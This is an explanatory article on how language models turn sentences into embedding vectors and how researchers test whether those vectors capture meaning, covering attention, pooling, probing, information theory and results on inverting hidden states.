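# Testing whether language models' sentence embeddings capture meaning

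## How a language model turns a sentence into numbers

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. Because numbers are easy to compare, a search engine can turn a query and a set of stored sentences into embeddings, then return the sentences whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Most sentence embeddings now come from language models or from models built on them, and people commonly say that they capture what a sentence means. They may, but good search results aren't enough to show it, because sentences about the same thing tend to share words, and a list that recorded only which words occur would also find many of the right sentences. Tests are needed to tell the two cases apart, and understanding those tests requires some idea of where the numbers come from.

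The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Given "so long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow, high for "all" and low for "of". A large language model is a neural network that does this after training on a very large amount of text. It typically has billions of adjustable numbers.

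### Tokens and fixed word vectors

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens match words fairly closely, but words in other languages tend to split into more pieces. In a German example from Jurafsky and Martin, the twelve-word title of a paper by Einstein becomes 27 tokens. This section uses the sentence "cats chase dogs" as its example, which we can reasonably treat as three tokens.

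Each token in the model's vocabulary has one row in a large table, the embedding matrix. The first step is a lookup: the program finds the row for "cats" and copies out its numbers. Such a list of numbers is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow or as a point in space. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that a lot of research on sentence embeddings starts from, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and, in its smaller version, 768 numbers for each. A toy table with three numbers per word is enough to show the arithmetic:

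- cats = (2, 1, 0)
- dogs = (1, 2, 0)
- chase = (0, 1, 2)

These values are invented. Real ones are learned in training, and the reason to expect them to be useful is the distributional hypothesis of the 1950s, which proposes that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Someone who does not know the word "difficult", but often sees it near the same words as "hard", such as "steep hill" and "decision", can guess that the two mean roughly the same.

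A group at Google turned this idea into a fast training method, word2vec (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*). One version adjusted the vector of each word in a large text to better predict the words up to ten places to either side. The training used no definitions, but directions in the resulting space matched relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector closest to "queen". This version got 55 percent of 8,869 analogy questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms and so on) exactly right, with the words in each question excluded as possible answers.

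"Closest" usually means closest in direction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For "cats" and "dogs" the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. Each vector has length √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. For "cats" and "chase" it is 1/5, or 0.2. Two vectors that point the same way score 1 however long they are, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

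Two words can have a high cosine similarity without being interchangeable. "Hot" and "cold" both appear in "the water was ___" and "it's ___ outside today", so a method that learns from neighbouring words gives them similar vectors. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), a university lecture, concludes that this kind of similarity reflects how related words are in topic but misses other aspects of meaning. The same concern applies to sentence embeddings.

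### Why adding up the words is not enough

The easiest way to get one vector for a sentence is to add the word vectors, or average them. With the toy table:

- cats + chase + dogs = (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) + (1, 2, 0) = (3, 4, 2)
- dogs + chase + cats = (1, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 2) + (2, 1, 0) = (3, 4, 2)

The two sentences describe opposite events, but their sums are identical, so their cosine is exactly 1. The sums would also be identical with 768 numbers per word, or with any other values in the table, because addition gives the same result in any order. Suppose the table also holds "pursue" = (0, 2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.8 with "chase". Then "cats pursue dogs" sums to (3, 5, 1), and its cosine with "cats chase dogs" is about 0.97. The near-paraphrase therefore has a lower cosine with "cats chase dogs" than the reversed sentence does.

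Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, who helped build word vectors, described two inherent limitations of word representations in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). One is their "indifference to word order", and the other is their inability to represent idiomatic phrases. For example, combining the meanings of "air" and "Canada" does not give the meaning of "Air Canada".

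The sum lacks compositionality, the dependence of a sentence's meaning on both its words and how they are combined. Compositionality has no single accepted definition. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) give a stricter one from formal semantics, in which the truth value of a complex expression depends only on its symbols and the syntactic rules that combine them. Their examples show why linguists care about compositionality. A reader understands "man bites dog" without ever having heard of such an event, and anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

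Linguists describe the difference between the two toy sentences using thematic roles, the parts that participants play in an event. In "cats chase dogs", the cats are the agent (the doer) and the dogs are the patient (the one affected). In "dogs chase cats", the roles swap. Word order alone doesn't determine these roles, since the dogs come first in "dogs are chased by cats" but are still the patient.

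Binding means linking each participant to its role. A vector without binding could record that cats and dogs are present, and that one chases the other, but not which one does the chasing.

Multiplying the vectors number by number instead of adding them also loses word order, so both toy sentences come out as (0, 2, 0). Fodor and colleagues point out that circular convolution, a more elaborate way of mixing two vectors, has the same flaw. The tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, can preserve differences in word order and role, but the length of the resulting vector grows exponentially with the number of words.

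The plain sum or average of word vectors still serves as a point of comparison, called the word-averaging baseline. Fodor and colleagues describe additive models as a useful non-compositional baseline for more complex ones. If a sophisticated model does no better on a test than averaged word vectors, that level of success requires only knowing which words are in the sentence.

### Inside a transformer

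Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The central operation in a transformer is attention, which lets one token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) start with a simplified version, in which the new vector for token *i* is a weighted sum of the vectors available to it, with more weight for those similar to token *i*'s current vector.

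$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. In "cats chase dogs", the dot products of "dogs" with "cats", "chase" and "dogs" are 4, 2 and 5. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.259, 0.035 and 0.705. The weighted sum, about (1.22, 1.71, 0.07), is the new vector for "dogs", which now includes some information from "cats".

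Real attention adds learned parts. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query (used when the token is looking for a match), a key (used when others compare themselves with it) and a value (what it passes on). With *Q*, *K* and *V* for the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and *d* for the length of a key, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

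Because the matrices are learned, a token need not give the most weight to tokens that resemble it. For example, a verb could give more weight to its subject. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Attention alone does not fix the word-order problem. If every token can draw on every other, "dogs" has the same three dot products in "dogs chase cats" as in "cats chase dogs", so it gets the same new vector. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector to each token's vector at the start. In the toy sentence, suppose the position vectors are (1, 0, 0) for first place, (0, 0, 0) for second and (0, 0, 1) for third. "Cats" then starts as (3, 1, 0) when it comes first and as (2, 1, 1) when it comes last.

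Marking positions is not enough to distinguish the two sentences' totals either. The three inputs for each sentence add up to (4, 4, 3), because both totals include the same words and the same positions. The totals differ only after attention mixes the position-marked vectors. After one round of simplified attention, the three outputs for "cats chase dogs" add up to about (4.69, 3.94, 2.56), and those for "dogs chase cats" add up to about (4.26, 4.41, 2.46).

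Word order therefore affects the totals, but the cosine between them is still 0.995, and it isn't obvious from them which animal is doing the chasing. Having different vectors for two sentences is a much weaker property than having vectors from which one can recover the agent. A trained transformer has far more to work with than this toy example, but only experiments can show whether the agent can be recovered from its vectors.

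After attention, a small network processes each token's vector separately. These two steps make up one layer, and Jurafsky and Martin give a range from 12 layers to 96 or more. Each layer adds its result to the token's vector rather than replacing it, so each token has a running total that passes through the whole model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and describe attention heads as moving information from one token's stream into another's. A hidden state is the value of one token's stream after one layer.

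Hidden states can represent the same word differently in different sentences, which fixed vectors cannot do. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but the lookup table has only one row for "it".

The kind of model determines whether the hidden state for "it" differs between the two sentences. In models that generate text, such as the GPT series, a mask blocks each token from drawing on later ones. The two sentences are identical up to and including "it", so the hidden state for "it" is the same in both. Only the hidden states from "tired" or "wide" onwards can differ. Similarly, in "cats chase dogs", only the hidden state for "dogs" draws on all three words.

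BERT has no such mask, so every hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. To train it, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15 percent of the tokens, hid most of those, and had the model predict the originals from the context on both sides.

The two kinds of model also differ in what their last layers are for. Jurafsky and Martin note that near the top of a left-to-right model, a token's stream usually represents the *following* token, because the final step uses the stream to predict that token. The last hidden state for "dogs" may therefore reflect the next token as much as "dogs" itself.

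### Four things called "embeddings"

BERT adds a special marker before the sentence and another after it, so "cats chase dogs" becomes five tokens. Each of its twelve layers produces one hidden state per token, for a total of sixty vectors of 768 numbers each. None of these is the vector for the whole sentence, so a tester gets one by picking a layer and applying a pooling rule, such as averaging that layer's hidden states or keeping only the last.

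Researchers use the word "embedding" for at least four of the objects involved, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

| What "embedding" may refer to | One vector for each | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Row of the input lookup table | token in the vocabulary | nothing, once training is over |
| Hidden state | token at a layer, in a given text | the other tokens it can draw on |
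| Pooled sentence vector | sentence | the words, and also their order if hidden states went into the pool |
| Output of a trained embedding model | text | the same, plus further training on which texts belong together |

Elhage and colleagues avoid calling residual stream vectors "embeddings", partly because they think the stream often sets aside room for information about *other* tokens, which the word does not suggest. Their objection is fair, because a hidden state for "dogs" may carry information about other tokens as well as a better representation of the word "dogs".

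Researchers moved from pooled vectors to embedding models soon after BERT. Devlin and colleagues used the final hidden state of BERT's front marker to classify whole texts, but they warned in a footnote that this vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", that is, without further training on a particular task.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, used seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They tested how closely ranking the pairs by the cosine between their sentence vectors matched the human ranking, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The front marker's vector averaged 29, and the mean of BERT's final hidden states averaged 55. Averaged GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors much like those of word2vec, reached 61. On this measure, a method that ignores word order therefore beat a twelve-layer transformer.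 This shows that the plain cosine between pooled states is a poor way to extract the information in BERT's states, not that those states hold less information than GloVe's vectors.

To address this, they trained BERT to compare sentences. They ran two sentences through identical copies of BERT and averaged each copy's final hidden states into one vector. They then trained a classifier to use the two vectors and the difference between them to predict whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or neither. Training used about a million labelled pairs and adjusted both BERT and the classifier. Afterwards, the plain cosine between two sentence vectors scored 75 on the same seven collections. The resulting model, Sentence-BERT, is an embedding model in the fourth sense listed in the table.

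## Stating the claim so that it can fail

"Captures the meaning" covers at least five claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, someone could read Sentence-BERT's higher score as showing that "the new vectors capture meaning better" and still not know whether the vector for "cats chase dogs" can be used to work out which animal is chasing.

| Claim | What it predicts for "cats chase dogs" | A result that would refute it |
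|---|---|---|
| Presence: the vector contains the information | The vector differs from the one for "dogs chase cats" | Both sentences get the same vector |
| Extraction: a simple predictor can read the information | A linear classifier can name the agent | On new sentences, the best such classifier does no better than it would without the vector |
| Similarity: the information shapes the distances between vectors | "Cats pursue dogs" is closer than "dogs chase cats" | The reversed sentence is closer |
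| Use: the model relies on the information | The model's answer to "who is chasing?" depends on the part of the vector that marks the agent | Editing that part to mark the other animal leaves the answer unchanged |
| New combinations: the result extends beyond the training examples | A classifier that never met cats chasing dogs in training still names the agent | Accuracy falls to chance on new combinations of familiar words |

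The usual example of a simple predictor is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results, and picks a label based on whether the total is above a threshold.

The sum of word vectors already fails the presence claim for roles, since it is the same for both sentences. A transformer's vectors are harder to judge, partly because some of the claims can be true while others are false. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over half of the variation between vectors and the hard one only about 5 percent. If thematic roles were like the hard feature, a linear classifier could extract them and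 the model could depend on them, yet they would barely affect the cosine between two sentences. A failed similarity test therefore doesn't show that roles can't be extracted or that the model doesn't use them.

A model can also use information that is hard to extract. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. An observer without the key could not read the data from the intermediate numbers, although the whole calculation depends on those numbers.

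The more common worry is that information can be extracted from an embedding even if the model doesn't use it. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity should count as representing something only if, among other things, the system uses that information to perform its task. None of the five claims settles whether a system that meets such a standard also understands the sentence.

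### Choosing a part of the meaning

"Meaning" needs narrowing as much as "captures" does. The table lists five parts of sentence meaning that a tester might choose to test, each with a pair of sentences that isolates it.

| Part of meaning | Example pair | How the two sentences relate |
|---|---|---|
| Thematic roles | "The nurse called the pilot" / "The pilot called the nurse" | Same words, different caller |
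| Negation | "The shop is open" / "The shop is not open" | One extra word reverses the truth value |
| Quantifiers | "All the eggs broke" / "Some of the eggs broke" | The second can be true when the first is false |
| Entailment | "A girl is playing the violin" / "A girl is playing an instrument" | The first guarantees the second, but not the other way round |
| Paraphrase | "The nurse called the pilot" / "The pilot got a phone call from the nurse" | Different words, same event |

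A good result on one row is no evidence about the others. Sentences in a role pair use the same words but should get different vectors, while paraphrases use different words but should get close vectors. A scheme that gave every sentence its own arbitrary vector would separate all the role pairs and fail on all the paraphrases.

Entailment runs in one direction, but the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot show which sentence entails the other, however good the vectors are. A test of entailment needs a predictor that treats the two vectors differently, like the classifier used to train Sentence-BERT.

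### Why presence is too weak

Information theory gives the presence claim an exact form. Let *S* be a sentence drawn at random from some collection, and let *T* be the property of interest, such as which animal is the agent. The entropy *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The mutual information between *T* and *S* is the amount by which seeing the sentence reduces that uncertainty:

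$$I(T;S) = H(T) - H(T \mid S)$$

Suppose the collection holds only "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", in equal numbers. Each animal is the agent half the time, so *H*(*T*) is 1 bit. The sentence identifies the agent, so it carries 1 bit about the agent. The sum of the word vectors is the same for both sentences, so it carries 0 bits. If a method gives the two sentences different vectors, those vectors carry the full 1 bit, even if they differ only in the ninth decimal place.

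No method can do better than that. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem: if a vector *f*(*S*) is computed from the sentence alone, then

$$I(T;f(S)) \le I(T;S)$$

A language model can lose information about a sentence, but its vector cannot contain more about the sentence's meaning than the sentence did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that under a mild assumption BERT loses nothing either. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector twice for different inputs. In that case some function *f*⁻¹ turns the vectors back into the sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

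$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S)) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) = I(T;S)$$

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about any property of the sentence than the sentence itself does. If the sentence can be recovered from the vectors, the two contain exactly the same amount. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, if "encoding" means mutual information, there is no point in searching BERT's vectors for syntax, because the answer is known before the experiment starts.

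They supported the assumption with a counting argument. One could list all possible sentences one by one, whereas vectors of real numbers form a continuum, so two sentences should essentially never have exactly the same vector. This is plausible, but it isn't a proof about transformers, and it ignores the fact that computers round numbers.

### Do distinct sentences always get distinct vectors?

Five years later, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) published a proof for decoder-only transformers, a large family of models that process text from left to right. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* shows that, with probability one, the function from prompts to the last token's final hidden state is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different hidden states.

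The argument treats the squared distance between the final vectors of any two different prompts as a function of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). If every component of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), that distance is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set of values with no volume. One can construct values that give the two prompts different final vectors, which rules out the first case. Random starting values then have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set, and training for any finite number of steps with gradient descent, the usual method, keeps that probability at zero.

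The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, starting values from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training steps of moderate size. Someone could still deliberately make two tokens indistinguishable by giving them identical rows in the lookup table.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same vector. They compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions in any of six models. In the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

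They even recovered the text from the hidden states. In a left-to-right model, the first token's hidden state depends on that token alone, so their program tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. About a tenth of those prompts were random strings of tokens. The method worked just as well on them as on real sentences, which suggests that recovering the text is little evidence that the hidden states capture meaning.

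Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the number of search steps and testing up to five times as many candidate tokens raised this to 97.5 percent. The hidden states held the same kind of information in both runs, and the improvement came from the more extensive search.

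Both recovery methods need the model's own weights and a hidden state for every token, not just one vector for the sentence. Nikolaou and colleagues say exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, whereas computers round. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested hidden states from a set of 100,000 texts and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding each number to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that for certain long, nearly identical sequences, the last token's vectors get closer as the sequences grow, until they round to the same values. Ordinary sentences at ordinary precision seem safe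 from both problems.

A broader objection is that transformers are not really invertible. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, distinguishes three senses of the word. In the strict sense, each possible output must come from exactly one input, where inputs include all vectors, not only those that represent text. Common architectures are not invertible in this sense because their linear maps, normalisation and attention can send different inputs to the same output. In a restricted sense, a model is invertible on a finite collection of texts if each text gets its own vector, and Badger agrees that practically all language models meet this condition. The third sense also requires that the inverse be feasible to compute.

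The strict objection doesn't contradict the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which covers only prompts made of tokens. The practical objection is stronger. Badger froze several language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the input from the last token's final vector. The second network got 35 to 40 percent of the tokens right for 16-token inputs, but only 5 to 6 percent for 512-token inputs. A stronger network might do better, but the method did work on vectors that held more information about the input. In smaller transformers with 512-token inputs, it recovered 33.5 percent of tokens when the model had been trained to reproduce its whole input, 5.0 percent when it had been trained to predict the next token, and 4.7 percent when it was untrained.

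Reconstructing a sentence's wording from its embedding is the wrong test of whether the embedding captures meaning. An embedding that recorded meaning perfectly, and nothing else, would give "the nurse called the pilot" and its exact paraphrases the same vector. It would not be injective, so nobody could recover the original wording from it. Injectivity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for capturing meaning.

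### Usable information

Mutual information is a problematic measure because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to an ordinary reader.

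Their remedy is to name the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a stated class of predictors, for example all linear classifiers that output probabilities. Given a vector *x*, a predictor *f* assigns a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each possible answer *y*. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right answer. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the class can reach:

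$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the predictor sees the vector, compared with when it sees nothing (∅):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is mutual information again. With a smaller class, the result can be much lower.

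A hash code, a scrambled label that a program computes from a text, shows how much lower. A good hash code gives different texts different labels in practice, but similar texts do not get similar labels. Here are two-digit toy hash codes for four sentences, next to a more helpful code for the same sentences.

| Sentence | Hash code | Helpful code |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
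| cats pursue dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dogs pursue cats | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both codes identify every sentence, so if the four sentences are equally common, both codes have 1 bit of mutual information with the agent. In the helpful code, the first digit encodes the agent, so a linear classifier can read it and the usable information is also 1 bit.

With the hash code, cats are the agent when the two digits match. A linear classifier would need weighted totals above its threshold for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and below it for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But with weights *a* and *b*, the first two totals add up to *a* + *b*, and so do the last two, so the first two cannot both be above the threshold while the last two are both below it. On average, a linear predictor does best by assigning a probability of 50 percent every time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and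 makes the usable information zero.

Replacing the first digit of the hash code with 1 if the digits match and 0 if they don't turns it into the helpful code. This raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1. Xu and colleagues stress that computation can create usable information, which is a departure from the data-processing inequality. This also answers the puzzle that Pimentel and colleagues raised, because a language model can make a sentence's contents easy to read even though it cannot add to them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the same reply in *Conditional probing* with an even simpler code, which gives each sentence a unique whole number. That code has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but is far less useful.

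With a realistic hash of 256 bits, a linear classifier has enough weights that it could probably label a hundred training sentences perfectly, whatever the labels were. On new sentences it would do no better than chance. Testers therefore have to measure usable information on sentences that the predictor has not seen.

Pimentel and colleagues had themselves seen the gap between what vectors contain and what a predictor can extract. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less about a word's part of speech than fixed word vectors do. Yet in six of the eleven languages they tested, their estimates for BERT were no higher than those for fixed vectors, which they attributed to limited training data. They called for a proper definition of "ease of extraction". Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, then offered one that also accounts for how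 many examples the predictor has learned from. With very few examples, a predictor given BERT's long vectors can do worse than one given no vector, because it picks up accidental patterns.

### What a predictor should have to beat

Usable information about the agent is still not quite what this subject needs. In "the chef chopped the onion", the words alone give the agent away, so a classifier could score well using a vector with no trace of word order. Hewitt and colleagues handle such cases by giving the predictor a baseline *B* from the start and measuring only what the vector adds:

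$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X)$$

If *B* is the average of the word vectors, this is close to asking whether an embedding holds more information than a list of the sentence's words.

The answer depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, and no choice is right for every purpose. If linear classifiers fail, that shows only that linear classifiers can't extract the property, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers often take poor performance to mean the property is absent. One sensible rule is to pick the class that matches whatever will use the vector in practice. For example, a search engine that ranks by cosine cannot use information that doesn't affect any cosine.

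To test what a component inside the model can extract, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) suggest using a predictor with the same form as that component. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, they trained a predictor shaped like an attention head to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT's hidden states. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits. However, none of BERT's own heads produced attention weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure. A head could extract most of the syntax, but whether BERT does so remained open, and measuring how much can be extracted cannot settle it.

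A claim that can fail has to state all of these choices. For example, "A linear classifier given the average of BERT's final hidden states can identify the agent in sentences whose combinations of nouns and verbs are absent from its training data, and does so more accurately than the same classifier given averaged word vectors." This claim is false if the two classifiers are equally accurate.

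## Getting a sentence vector out of a model

*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) both took sentence vectors from Llama-2-7B, a left-to-right model from Meta, and scored them against human similarity ratings for the same sentence pairs. The scores ranged from 11 to 83, where 100 is perfect agreement, depending on the extraction method, even though the model's weights stayed the same. A low score can therefore reflect the extraction method rather than the model, so a tester needs a reason for each choice in the extraction.

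### Base model or embedding model

A base model has learned only to predict words, while the further training that turns it into an embedding model is usually contrastive. Each contrastive training example has an anchor text, a positive that belongs with it (such as a paraphrase, or the answer to a question) and several negatives that do not. With *a*, *p* and *n* for their vectors, a common penalty is

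$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\cos(a,n)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a small number that exaggerates differences between cosines. Suppose τ is 0.1, the anchor's cosine with the positive is 0.8, and its cosines with two negatives are 0.7 and 0.2. The exponentials are about 2981, 1097 and 7, so the fraction is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.32. Training lowers the penalty by pulling the positive closer and pushing the negatives away, and nearly all of the push goes to the negative at 0.7.

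Zhang and colleagues' own recipe used 1,024,000 examples. The negatives were other texts from the same batch, plus "hard" negatives that a separate model had picked in advance.

Hard negatives in the training data make a test of meaning harder to interpret. If the data include "the pilot called the nurse" as a negative for "the nurse called the pilot", the model has been trained directly to tell the two apart. Passing a role test then shows that the vectors separate roles, which is what someone building a search engine wants to know. It is much weaker evidence of what a model learns from word prediction alone, which has to be tested on a base model.

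In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) show that further training can change how much information about other words can be extracted from a word's hidden state. They trained a classifier on five-word sentences to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is animate, from the final hidden state of each word in turn. With base Llama models, the classifier had severe difficulty when the hidden state came from a word before the one whose property it was predicting. They then removed the mask that blocks later tokens and trained the model to work without it. This fixed the problem but made information about earlier words harder to extract. After additional contrastive training, the classifier could largely recover information about both earlier and later words.

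Many models also come in an instruction-tuned version, trained to follow requests. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used 2,539 word triplets to test whether cosine similarity matched people's judgments about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The base version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with most people on 66 percent of triplets, and the tuned version on 79 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 81 and 82 percent, so the effect of tuning depends on the model.

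### Which layer

The final layer is often a poor choice for a base model, though it is the default. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models, including BERT, Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 text classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Comparing the best of many layers with a single fixed one favours the intermediate layers somewhat, but that probably doesn't explain all of a 16-point gap.

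The best layer for similarity ratings seems to come later. Lin and colleagues compared layers in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, using prompts for a one-word summary. The last layer again scored below the best one, but the second-to-last scored highest or close to it.

The likely reason is that the final layer serves to predict the next word. Zhang and colleagues point out that word prediction is a kind of contrastive training in which the positive is the next word. It pulls the final hidden state towards the output vector for that word and pushes it away from the vectors for other words. In their example, a sentence about a merger ends with a CEO saying "the deal was done", and a sentence about a patient ends with a surgeon saying "the procedure was done". Just before "done", both lead to similar predictions, so the final hidden states may be close even though the sentences have little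 else in common.

The same reasoning suggests using the final layer of an embedding model, because contrastive training usually acts on that layer. *Exploring Dowker Homology for Sentence Similarity* (2026) supports this with tests of every layer of ten models on 256 rated sentence pairs. In the models trained for sentence embedding, averaged hidden states always scored highest at the final layer, sometimes after scores rose steeply over the last few layers.

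No single rule for choosing a layer works for every model. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement with people rose fairly steadily through most of OpenELM-1.1B's layers but had two peaks in Gemma2-2B. Averaging over layers doesn't avoid the problem either, since the score of 11 for Llama-2-7B came from averaging hidden states over all its layers.

Other vectors inside the model may work better than hidden states. *DySem* (2026) compared the final hidden state with the accumulated outputs of the attention steps and of the small networks that follow them. The attention outputs did best in 61 of 70 combinations of model and task, and the hidden state did best in the other nine. Zhang and colleagues averaged attention's value vectors, which are what each token passes on to others. With Llama-2-7B, this beat every method they tried that used hidden states without an extra prompt, on all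 three of their similarity datasets. However, Linhardt and colleagues found that the residual stream often did best on single words.

A fair way to choose a layer is to compare layers on one set of sentences and report the chosen layer's score on another. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) recommends using a validation set for this. It took the output from the 27th layer for two prompts and from the second-to-last layer for a third. Linhardt and colleagues instead report each model's highest score across all layers. This is a reasonable way to test whether *any* layer agrees with people, but it overstates how well a layer chosen in advance would do.

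### Which token

BERT has no causal mask, so any token's vector could in principle represent the sentence. The obvious candidate is the vector for [CLS], the marker at the front, but Reimers and Gurevych found that without further training it did much worse than the average of the token vectors.

In a left-to-right model, the attention mask blocks each token from using later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. A plain average over the three tokens of "cats chase dogs" therefore gives two thirds of the weight to states computed from only part of the sentence. A common compromise is the position-weighted mean, which weights each state by its position divided by the sum of the positions. For three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

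Without a prompt, the last token is often among the worst choices for a sentence vector. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared pooling rules by how well the resulting distances matched people's choices between automatic transcripts of speech. With Qwen3.5-27B, the last token matched 59 percent of the time, while every other rule matched at least 74 percent of the time. The paper's explanation is that the last token's vector is used to predict whatever follows a finished sentence, which has little to do with the sentence's meaning. In a related comparison, *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) found that plain and weighted averages consistently performed well.

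The scores for Llama-2-7B on STS-B, a standard set of rated sentence pairs, show the same pattern until a prompt enters.

| How the vector was made | Zhang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, no prompt | 45.7 | 31.5 |
| Plain average, no prompt | – | 42.1 |
| Position-weighted average, no prompt | 58.0 | – |
| One-word prompt, last token | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| One-word prompt, plain average | – | 46.6 |
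| One-word prompt, last token, with reversed text | – | 81.7 |

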